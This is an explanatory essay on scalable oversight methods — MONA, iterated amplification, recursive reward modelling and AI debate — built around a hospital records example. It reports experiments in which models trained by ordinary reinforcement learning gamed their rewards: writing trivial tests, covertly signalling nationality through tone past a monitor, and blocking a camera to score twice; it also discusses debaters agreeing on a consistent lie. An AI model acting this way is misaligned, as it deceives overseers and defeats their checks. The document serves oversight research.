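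Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because the December reward counts towards the March action. At step $t$, in situation $s_t$, it trains the AI to choose the action $a_t$ that maximizes

$$r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops the sum and puts the overseer's opinion in its place:

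$$r^I(s_t,a_t)+r^A(s_t,a_t).$$

The first term is the immediate reward and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps later. Developers cut each recorded run into single steps, add the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and train as usual. The AI can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's forecasts.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to show why the incentive disappears. An AI has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. In ordinary training, a path runs from the March action through every later situation to the December reward. Under MONA, the December reward doesn't count for the March action, so there is no such path. Paths remain to the immediate reward and the approval, so the AI still gains by misleading the overseer about the current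 step.

Experiments in three settings compared MONA with ordinary training. In each, both methods received the same rewards at each step, but only ordinary training let later rewards affect earlier steps.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the problem. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary version typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. Because of a penalty of 0.002 per character, this scored 0.016 higher than sorting the list would have. The version trained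 with MONA sorted the list. It received less reward in training but did better on tests that the researchers had held back.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a decision based on finances can average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$. The ordinary version scored above that without setting off the monitor because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. Given identical figures, it wrote that the Welsh applicant had a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and the English one had "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary version's score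 fell sharply, while MONA's stayed at about 0.4.

The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, so the monitor may not be why it hid this information. In one run, a sign error made the monitor reward mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid them.

The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, where an agent had to push one into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera with one box could push in both and score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but MONA's agent didn't. When training started with an agent that always cheated, MONA trained it to stop. The approval came from an agent that already solved the task properly. With noisier approval, MONA's agent had to look more steps ahead to do well, but there was still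 some range of look-ahead where it did well without cheating.

These experiments are small, and two of them have only two steps. They show that the method removes a pressure towards cheating, but something still has to favour the honest action. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked Lindner, who worked on MONA, why the model wouldn't write trivial tests, since they are perfectly correct. Lindner answered that the scoring model probably rated thorough tests higher even though its instructions were about correctness, much as a person would find ten identical tests odd. The team hadn't tried scoring correctness alone. MONA may therefore depend on raters at least vaguely sensing that the first step of a cheat is strange.

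MONA also can't stop cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer for each test. MONA would give the hospital no protection if a year's work were delivered as one step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. Filan raised a related objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. A person who approves the first paragraph of a book is imagining the rest of it, and an AI can learn to write openings that make people imagine the wrong book. The rosy January memo misleads people in the same way, and MONA would reward it.

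### What foresight costs

Farquhar and colleagues also tested hindsight in the loan task. Instead of using the scorer's opinion of each summary, they scored the result of a decision that a separate, fixed model made from the summary. The AI soon learned to slant its summaries so that this model also responded to nationality. RLHS is similar in that it scores advice by what happens after somebody acts on it. Hindsight was harmless in the shop because the final score measured what the customer wanted, but the loan score rewarded discrimination, so hindsight trained the AI to write summaries that encouraged it.

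The better time to rate depends on whether the AI can more easily influence the director's expectations in January or the evidence in December. Rating in hindsight is safer for a chatbot that only answers a question, but the case for rating in foresight is stronger for an AI that will spend the year running the project and writing the reports, as long as there is another check on the honesty of each step.

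MONA can keep an AI from learning good plans as well as bad ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that an AI trained with MONA could have learned the move, because no overseer would have approved it. In Go that would be only a loss, since the rules determine who won. When the December score may be wrong, a baffling plan with a high score could be either a brilliant idea or a way of exploiting an error in the score. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of the time with MONA, since developers could still catch most cheating by watching for it.

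An AI guided by the director's foresight can still do better than one that copies the director. Suppose the director can accurately judge how well things would go if the AI took one action and the director then took over. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI that always picks the action rated highest this way does at least as well as the director would alone. The proof uses a standard result about improving a policy one step at a time.

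The director could ask for less than that and approve any action that seems useful, without knowing how to finish the plan. This allows more plans, and it is how approval worked in the programming and loan experiments. The director could also commission a research team, or open a prediction market in which traders bet on how the project will score. But traders don't have to explain the score to earn money from predicting it, so a trader in the loan task who noticed the hidden signal about nationality could bet on a high score without saying why.

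## How can people judge work that is too large for them to check?

A plan for replacing the hospital's records system might run to 400 pages and cover contracts, databases, staff training and thirty wards. The director couldn't rate such a plan fairly alone, and training an AI needs thousands of ratings, far more than a research team could supply. *Amplification* gives the director AI helpers so that they can judge the plan together. *Distillation* trains a model to reproduce their answers faster than they can. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) alternate the two steps, using each new model as the helper in the next round. They call this *iterated amplification*.

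### One cycle at the hospital

Suppose the current model can answer narrow questions about hospital software but gives poor advice on whole projects. The hospital's director wants to know whether to replace the software this year, and splits that question into four smaller ones. A separate copy of the model answers each one (the answers are invented for this example).

| The director's question | The copy's answer |
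|---|---|
| What would a new system cost over five years? | £6 million, against £4 million for keeping the old one |
| How many harmful medication errors would it prevent? | About 40 a year |
| How much would the switch disrupt the wards? | Each ward would work slowly for three weeks |
| What could go badly wrong? | Allergy records might not transfer correctly |

The director then combines the answers. Preventing 40 harmful errors a year seems worth £2 million and three slow weeks per ward, but the allergy records are a worry. The director's final answer is to replace the system one ward at a time, after testing the transfer of allergy records.

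Developers save the original question with this final answer, without the steps in between. Once they have many such pairs, they train the model to give the final answer directly. The new model can advise on a whole project by itself, roughly as well as the director could with four copies of the old model. In the next cycle, the director can ask a larger question, such as in what order a group of eight hospitals should replace their systems, and have copies of the new model assess each hospital.

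At first the helpers' answers are random, so the director ignores them and answers some easy questions alone. The model learns to imitate those answers, which makes it a slightly useful helper, and the director can then answer slightly harder questions with its help. Even if ten copies of the model working together do only 10% better than one, their answers are still worth learning from.

The copies supplied estimates, but the director decided how much disruption is worth accepting to prevent an error. This is why Christiano and colleagues keep a human in the process. No outside score defines a good answer, so the goal exists only in how the person splits questions and combines answers. Their example compares two designs for a city's transport system, where learning from real results would mean waiting ten years for each data point.

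Splitting and combining by hand would still take too much of the director's time, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate how the director does it. This model produces the training pairs. The director keeps adding examples, because the helpers' answers change as the helpers improve. Most of the training then relies on predictions of the director's judgement, as in RLHF.

### A person consulting copies of the process

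If every question splits into five, the first cycle produces a model that stands in for six people: the director and five helpers, each as good as an unaided director. After two cycles the model stands in for 31 people, after three for 156, and after ten for about 12 million. The director never coordinates more than five helpers at once.

Christiano calls the endpoint HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". The name refers to itself because the process is recursive. A person answering a question may consult other people, who may consult others in the same way. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) notes that training would reach this limit only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and unlimited time. HCH is still useful for defining the training target, which is the answer the director would reach with unlimited help from people who think like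 the director.

Hubinger's case for HCH is that it consists entirely of people, whom developers can choose and instruct, so whatever the tree achieves should come from human thinking. Those people could still follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose. The tree might also be less capable than its size suggests, because adding people won't help if a hard problem needs a sudden insight that no division of labour can reproduce. A director who has never studied databases would be consulting copies who haven't studied them either, so the tree would have to work the subject out in written messages. Byrnes's doubts about learning a new field from notes apply here too.

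### Copying the assisted director or pleasing them

In the cycle above, the model learned to give the same answer as the assisted director. Developers could instead have the model propose an answer and the assisted director rate it. Hubinger calls these versions *imitative* and *approval-based* amplification.

As with ordinary ratings, approval lets the model propose plans that the director and helpers would never have thought of, including bad plans that sound convincing. Hubinger points out that developers will notice if bad ideas fail quickly, but if the ideas take years to fail, approval may look like the better method for a long time.

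Approval also changes the endpoint. The tree now contains models as well as people, and each model is optimized for the approval of the person it advises. Hubinger finds it hard to guarantee anything about such a tree's behavior. One variant makes HCH the endpoint again, in which the assisted director rates the model's answer by how close it is to what the director would have said before seeing it. But then the model again gets no extra reward for having a better idea than the director's.

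Imitation has a more practical weakness. Copying exactly what a person would do can be harder than doing the job, and an approximate copy may leave out the part that matters. For example, a robot that moves almost like a person picking up a glass may fail to grasp it.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose a version called *recursive reward modelling*, in which the helpers help evaluate finished work. Developers first train simple helpers on tasks that the user can rate alone. The user then rates a more capable AI with the aid of these helpers, and that AI can later help rate a still more capable one. To train an AI that writes fantasy novels, for example, the user would have helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. For the hospital's 400-page plan, one helper might check the cost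 tables and another might list the wards that the plan leaves out.

The method relies on work being easier to evaluate than to produce, which is often true. For example, known methods can take exponentially long to find a round trip that visits every ward exactly once, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. However, a bare yes-or-no answer, such as whether to replace a system, takes as much work to check as to reach. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can also demand an explanation, and that explanations are usually easier to check than to produce.

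The checks also have to cover everything that matters. If no helper examines security, the AI may neglect it, because doing so won't lower its reward. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI propose the list of checks and another look for gaps in it.

Hubinger counts recursive reward modelling as a form of amplification that uses a learned reward instead of imitation. Because the AI is trained to pursue this reward over many steps, it can learn long strategies that approval of single steps would not teach. Training over many steps also brings back the incentive for multi-step cheating that MONA was designed to remove.

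### Do hard questions split into checkable parts?

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five puzzles with known answers. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to find where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. The question about 20 applications splits into two easier ones: where does the item end up after 10, and where does that result end up after 10 more? The model learned all five puzzles nearly as fast as a model trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Training on correct answers required tens of millions of them, while iterated amplification required between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that split the questions.

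That procedure was a short program, because the puzzles split in obvious ways. The experiments therefore show that the training cycle can work without anyone supplying correct final answers, but give no evidence that people can split a question like the director's.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) moved to a task that people care about, summarising novels. A program cut each novel into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, until one summary of the book remained. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries written by the model. Someone judging a later summary had to read only the shorter summaries it was based on. If the novels had not been split, raters would have had to read them in full, and each piece of feedback would have cost over 50 times as much.

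For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than those people wrote, and many read like lists of events. Wu and colleagues also did not try distillation, which would have meant training a single model to go straight from a book to its summary.

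Some of the mistakes came from the splitting itself. Given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a character asks for the heroine's hand, the model reported a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. Splitting may also lose a detail in a detective story that looks trivial until the last chapter, or resentment between two characters that builds up through incidents too small for a chapter summary.

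The same could happen at the hospital. Suppose the screen froze once in each of thirty wards while a nurse was entering a dose. Thirty helpers each write a sensible summary of one ward and leave out the incident as too minor. The director never learns that the system freezes in every ward. The director could discover this by asking every helper about frozen screens, but would have to suspect the problem first.

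Christiano and colleagues are optimistic because human organisations regularly outperform individuals, even though their members have conflicting interests and must work in parallel. Copies of a model, by contrast, can work one after another, and developers can train them all only to answer the question they receive. The comparison is encouraging, but organisations also rely on people who talk to each other for years and notice things that nobody asked about.

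The question was still open in 2026. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists as unsolved problems which tasks can usefully be split into parts and how to preserve the purpose of the oversight when they are. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds it unclear whether amplification, recursive reward modelling or debate would work for research whose results are hard to judge. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), rating individual steps works well in mathematics, where many steps have checkable answers, but open-ended work often has none. The same paper says it is too early to rank step ratings, recursive reward modelling and debate for AI agents in real use.

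Researchers have also found more modest uses for splitting tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes using it to direct human supervision to particular parts of a task. Splitting can also help people work out what they want. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a system for people who want a website but can't write a professional specification. It turns the request into a tree of small choices and asks the user to pick or rank options, or to answer "don't care" or "don't know". Each answer changes the questions that follow.

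Zhou and colleagues took specifications based on real websites and counted how many of their requirements the system recovered. With GPT-5, the system recovered 67%, compared with 50% for an ordinary conversation and 48% for a coding tool that asked no questions. The gain was smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 57% in conversation to 62% with the system. Another AI model played the users in these tests, and the only human trial involved one person and ten cases.

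Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask the questions, and penalised it whenever the simulated user answered "don't care". This raised the share of recovered requirements only from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding a reward based on the real specification raised it to 55.9%. A user's interest in the questions appears to be a weak guide to whether they are the right ones. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system could also build on an early misunderstanding, so that every later question takes it further from what the user wants.

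### Do small errors grow?

Suppose the director's question splits into five parts, each part into five more, and each of those into five again. That makes $1+5+25+125=156$ questions. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of a new mistake, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, the chance of a correct result is $0.99^{156}$, or about 21%.

Mistakes don't always matter that much. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of a fresh mistake in splitting, combining or distilling, $b$ the number of parts, and $s$ the chance that one wrong part spoils the combined answer. If $e_n$ is the model's error rate after $n$ cycles, on questions that need all $n$ levels of splitting, then

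$$e_{n+1}=1-(1-\varepsilon)(1-s\,e_n)^b.$$

With $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $b=5$, the error rates are:

| Chance that a wrong part spoils the answer | At the start | After 1 cycle | After 2 cycles | After 3 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 5.9% | 27% | 79% |
| 40% | 1% | 3.0% | 6.7% | 14% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

While the error rates are small, the formula is close to $e_{n+1}\approx\varepsilon+bs\,e_n$. Errors level off if $bs$ is below 1 and keep growing if it is above 1. With five parts, they level off only if a wrong part spoils the answer less than one time in five. An estimate of £6.2 million instead of £6 million would hardly ever change the director's decision, but overlooking the allergy records could.

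Leike and colleagues left open whether training can dampen errors in this way. In the 2018 puzzles, accuracy fell slightly with each deeper level of splitting. In the book experiment, whole-book summaries received lower ratings than the summaries at any single level. Raters compared each summary only with the text directly beneath it, so a higher-level summary could get full marks for faithfully repeating the false marriage proposal.

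One way to dampen errors is to have several copies answer each part and vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each copy of GPT-4.1 mini chose a single move, and voting continued until one move was three votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and the winner must lead by $k$ votes, the winning move is right with probability

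$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k},$$

assuming that the votes are independent and that all the wrong votes go to the same alternative. The model's error rate was around one in a thousand, which would mean about a thousand wrong moves without voting. A lead of three reduces the error rate to about one in a billion, and the chance of completing the whole puzzle is then about 99.9%. The system did complete it, without a single error.

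Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps in advance and put the winning strategy in every prompt, so they tested only whether the copies could carry out a plan. The method also depends on the copies making different mistakes. To reduce shared mistakes, the system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

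When most copies make the same mistake, voting makes a correct result less likely. If each copy has a 40% chance of being right, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct result to 23%. At the hospital, a misleading brochure from the supplier could lead every copy to the same mistake. Plans are also harder to vote on than moves, because three copies may write three good plans that don't match.

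Christiano hopes that groups can make AIs safer as well as more accurate. In *universality and security amplification*, he imagines copies of himself that each have one bad day in a million. A large group of them would very rarely contain two bad members on the same day, so the group might have only one bad day in a billion. The argument again assumes that nothing affects all the copies at once, and Christiano acknowledges that some situations may be exceptions.

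Training also visits only a sample of the questions in a large tree, so it may never reach a mistake deep in one branch. In a debate, the opposing AI would have a reason to look for that mistake.

### When specialists can only rule answers out

Some questions can't be broken into smaller ones, and no single expert can answer them. But an expert may still be able to rule out an answer. A cardiologist, for example, may be certain that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to score an AI using such judgements.

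Suppose the hospital's new system keeps freezing, and the cause could be the network, the database, the login software or the computers on the wards. For each incident, an AI names one cause, and the developers pick one of four specialists at random and ask only whether the fault was in that specialist's part. If the specialist says yes, the developers know the correct answer; otherwise, they can rule out one option.

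Say the developers collect 200 incidents with a "no", and in 20 of them the AI had blamed the part that the specialist ruled out. A correct answer never coincides with a ruled-out option. A wrong one does so a third of the time, because the specialist was equally likely to come from any of the three parts that weren't at fault. The 20 exposed mistakes therefore suggest about 60 in total, which is an accuracy of 70%. In general, with $K$ options and a share $q$ of answers that avoid the ruled-out option, the estimated accuracy is

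$$A=1-(K-1)(1-q).$$

The AI can't tell which specialist the developers will ask, so its best strategy is to name the cause it rates most likely. The developers can therefore base a reward on a specialist's "no" even when nobody knows the right answer.

To be as precise as ordinary marking, the estimate needs $1+(K-2)/A$ times as many labels. That is about four times as many in the hospital example, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

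Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers, using those answers to simulate the specialists. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 nano's accuracy was 78%. Estimates from 300 simulated rule-outs averaged 77%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points across three runs. Rule-outs were more useful when added to ordinary labels, reducing the typical standard error from 2.4 to 1.8 points. Yin and colleagues then used rule-outs to guide two programs that search for better ways of combining calls to a language model. On three benchmarks, the programs found combinations that outperformed hand-designed ones.

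Real specialists may be unsure, and their fields may overlap. The method also needs a list of options that includes the right answer, so it suits a diagnosis better than a 400-page plan. If the system freezes only when a slow network is combined with a particular database setting, all four specialists might honestly say that the fault isn't in their field.

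## Why might a judge trust a debate between stronger AIs?

In amplification, no helper has a reason to look for another helper's mistakes. *Debate* rewards an AI for exposing its opponent's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two AIs. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. The winner might get +1 and the loser −1, so whatever one AI gains, the other loses.

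Alice and Bob can be two copies of one model, which keeps them about equally strong, and both improve by playing each other. After training, developers can use only the model's opening answer. They can also train a reward model to predict the judge's verdicts, as in RLHF, so that people judge only some of the debates.

Unlike school debaters, the AIs choose what to argue for. They may both give the same answer, or say that they don't know. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward an AI for admitting uncertainty, but only if it can defend that uncertainty. If Alice says that the evidence can't settle which records system is better, Bob can win by showing that one system has a clear advantage, if Alice can't match it with an advantage of the other.

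The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The prosecutor who grouped 29 innocent defendants with 30 guilty ones would have failed against an opponent who knew the same facts and could name the 29. But Irving and colleagues say that whether the assumption holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, list its possible failure as the weakness specific to debate, since people may be no easier to persuade of truths than of falsehoods.

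### From a 400-page plan to one patient's record

Suppose Alice tells the hospital director to replace the records system this spring, and Bob says to keep the old one for now. Bob argues that the switch would lose some patients' allergy records. Alice replies that the supplier's transfer program copies every allergy. Bob says it copies only those chosen from a menu, not those that nurses typed into a notes box. Alice insists that it copies the notes box too and points to a test transfer on one ward. Bob then names a patient on that ward whose penicillin allergy appears only in the notes box.

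The director opens that patient's record in the test copy of the new system. If the allergy is missing, Bob wins. The director can decide this without reading the 400-page plan or the transfer program's code.

If the allergy is missing, Alice loses even if everything else she said was right, because Bob needs to expose only one flaw that matters. In later training, she would do better to recommend fixing the transfer before replacing the system. If the allergy is there, Bob loses, and training makes him less likely to raise objections that fail when somebody checks.

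A full report would have to cover costs, training, contracts and every objection to each. The debate follows only one line of argument, on the assumption that Bob would have raised a stronger objection if he had one. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching two professionals play Go. An amateur can't judge their moves but can count the final score, and the winner is probably the better player.

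### What perfect debaters could prove

To see how far this could go, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a simple computer program, $H$, that runs in *polynomial time*: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, $H$ can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI supplies a solution and $H$ just checks it, $H$ can handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, such as a sudoku. In a debate, Alice can prove that the answer to question $q$ is yes if

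$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\,\forall x_4\cdots\; H(q,x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4,\ldots)=\text{yes}.$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_1$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement that works whatever he replies next, and so on until $H$ says yes. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle exactly the questions in the class PSPACE, which are those a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomically long time.

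For example, suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below $2^{60}$, which is about a billion billion. Alice states the total and the totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. The judge checks that the two smaller totals add up to the overall one. If they do but the overall total is wrong, at least one of the smaller totals must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue. After 60 divisions, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

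The judge can read even less than that. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a debate in which Alice writes out the result of every step of a calculation and Bob then gives the number of one step he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, Alice's result for the step, and the two earlier results it depends on. In a calculation with about a million yes-or-no steps, the step number takes 20 binary digits, so the judge reads 23 digits in all. They prove that the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of digits for anything debate can efficiently decide.

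These proofs assume optimal play, in which both debaters always find the best move, however much computation it takes. Bob, for example, has to know which half of the range contains the error, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with PSPACE an analogy and don't expect real AIs to solve every problem in the class. The comparison does show that a weak judge isn't necessarily what limits debate.

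### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and as far as they could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they studied.

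A dishonest debater can pick a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They assert the claim, argue that it supports their answer, and repeat this with other claims. If the answer is wrong, about half of these claims will be false, but neither debater may know which ones.

One illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. If the debaters keep dividing the ranges, almost every range they check will contain no factor.

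The same could happen at the hospital. Alice says the new system will cost £6 million and backs this with 400 separate estimates. Bob has learned from hundreds of similar projects that this one will cost more, but can't say which estimate is too low. If only one is badly wrong, checking ten at random has a 2.5% chance of finding it.

The judge can't side with Bob just because he says that a long argument must contain a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about 400 correct estimates. An honest argument can be just as long, because an expert who knows the answer from experience may still have to justify it in steps that a layperson can follow. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors or robust enough to hold despite a few.

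### Writing the whole argument out

*Doubly-efficient debate* avoids hidden flaws by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads the argument and points to a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. During training, the AIs predict what people would say about the other steps, so developers need human judgements only where the debaters disagree. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest debater can win this kind of debate with a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

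Human judgements vary, so a second version has Alice state probabilities. In one example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn. She leaves out one study and gives a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in that study. If Bob disputes this, developers show the study to human raters, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them find a clear flaw.

The number of judgements grows with the square of a constant $K$, but not with the length of the argument. $K$ measures how far the final answer's probability can move when the probabilities of individual judgements change. By the figures in the published protocol, even $K=1$ requires roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because the judge has to detect very small errors in Alice's probability.

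The greater difficulty is writing out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version that people can check is too long to produce. The AIs then have to divide the argument and explore only part of it, which brings back the problem of flaws that nobody can find.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues let Bob say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, so that he doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, divides her claim into parts. Bob, the *estimator*, gives the parts probabilities. Alice then chooses a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They divide that part in the same way, until they reach a claim that a person can judge. In the last round, Alice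 receives

$$a\,(h-p)$$

and Bob receives the negative of this. Here $p$ is Bob's probability, $h$ is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not, and $a$ is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right".

Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither AI knows which it is. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low. Nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and one time in ten she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing, even though Bob hasn't found the false claim.

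Earlier rounds work similarly, but the comparison is between Bob's probability for a claim and the probability implied by those he gives its parts. If he says that the whole plan will probably fail but that every part will probably work, Alice can earn a reward by predicting which of the two probabilities is higher.

An honest Alice may have trouble too. Suppose all ten claims are true and she knows it. A dishonest Bob can say that exactly one is false, and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. If the conclusion depends on all ten, his probabilities imply that a true conclusion is certainly false. But his probability for each claim is off by only 0.1, so Alice can gain very little by catching him.

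The protocol therefore needs the argument to be *stable*. If each part is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion should change with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ is a constant and a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. When ten claims must all be true, $\rho$ is 10, because a 10% doubt about each can be enough to defeat the conclusion.

An argument from a majority is more stable. Suppose 8 of 12 hospitals report fewer medication errors with the new system. To deny that most of the hospitals had fewer errors, Bob has to discredit at least two of the eight reports. If he spreads his doubt evenly, he has to doubt each report by 25%, so $\rho$ is 4. If Alice knows the reports are sound, she can earn a reward of 0.25 for catching Bob.

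Rewards also grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so what Bob loses by being caught late outweighs whatever he gained earlier. With 12 parts at each of three levels, Bob would need about $12^3=1{,}728$ debates to find one hidden flaw if he picked parts at random. Prover-estimator debate with $\rho=4$ gives a useful training signal after on the order of $4^3=64$ debates.

Debate needs stability only so that true arguments can win. Bob can beat a false argument even if it is unstable, so an honest Alice also loses if her only argument is unstable. This requirement rules out most mathematical proofs, because one wrong step ruins the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical claims and using debate for the rest.

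The guarantee also applies only on average, not to every debate. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts a claim is divided into. This is about 69 billion for 12 parts, so the AIs would have to divide claims into far fewer at a time. The proof shows that a good Bob exists but not how to train one, because it constructs him using the correct answers, which real training doesn't have. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the original theorem's definition of stability in a version dated July 2026.

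Even a stable argument can mislead if its evidence isn't independent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate has no good way of combining correlated evidence. If six of the eight favourable hospitals counted errors with the same faulty software, the judge could examine any one report closely and find nothing odd. Bob would have to bring up the shared software, and the judge would have to understand why it matters.

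### Can AIs learn to debate well?

In all these proofs, the debaters already know how the judge will decide. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn this.

Lechner and colleagues also question the idea that AIs surpass people mainly in raw computation. According to a widely held thesis in computer science, an ordinary computer, or at most a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any machine that anyone could build. If so, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of problems like those in PSPACE. When an AI such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve a very hard problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. They therefore measure how many wrong answers the debaters give while learning, instead of asking how hard a problem debaters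 with unlimited computing power could settle.

In each round, Alice proposes an answer, the AIs debate, and they see the judge's verdict but never the correct answer. To see how this can go wrong, suppose the same yes-or-no question comes up every day and Alice has two arguments to choose from. The judge always reaches the truth if she uses the first, but believes whatever Bob says if she uses the second. Suppose Alice happens to start with the wrong answer and the second argument.

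When Alice gives a wrong answer, Bob should contradict her. But if training judges Bob by his worst-case losses, all his strategies score the same, because a perfect Alice would beat every one of them. Bob may therefore agree with her. The judge then accepts the wrong answer, and Alice keeps repeating it because it won. She has a one-in-four chance of starting this way, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong. If training instead counts only the losses Bob could have avoided, he contradicts Alice, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before settling on the correct answer.

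Even with this remedy, cooperation can work better than opposition. Lechner and colleagues construct a problem where opposed debaters can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. When the debaters cooperate, Bob raises counter-arguments in good faith to help the judge reach the truth. This helps when the AIs already aim for the right answer, but debate was supposed to work without that assumption.

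### Do the debaters have to be truthful?

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate requires two equally able AIs, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. The usual reply is that neither AI has to care about the truth, as long as both try to win and the judge wants the truth. If honesty is the winning strategy, training will favour it, and one AI will expose the other's lies to earn the reward.

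The reply answers the objection that debate assumes honest AIs, but it doesn't show that training will produce them. The theorems often prove only that honesty is one winning strategy, and training may not find optimal play. Irving and colleagues worry, for example, that two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies, so one could start lying again and win for a while. They also warn against rewarding both AIs for seeming honest, because the two could then agree on a consistent lie. If a reward model gives most of the verdicts, most debates are no longer judged by a person who wants the truth.

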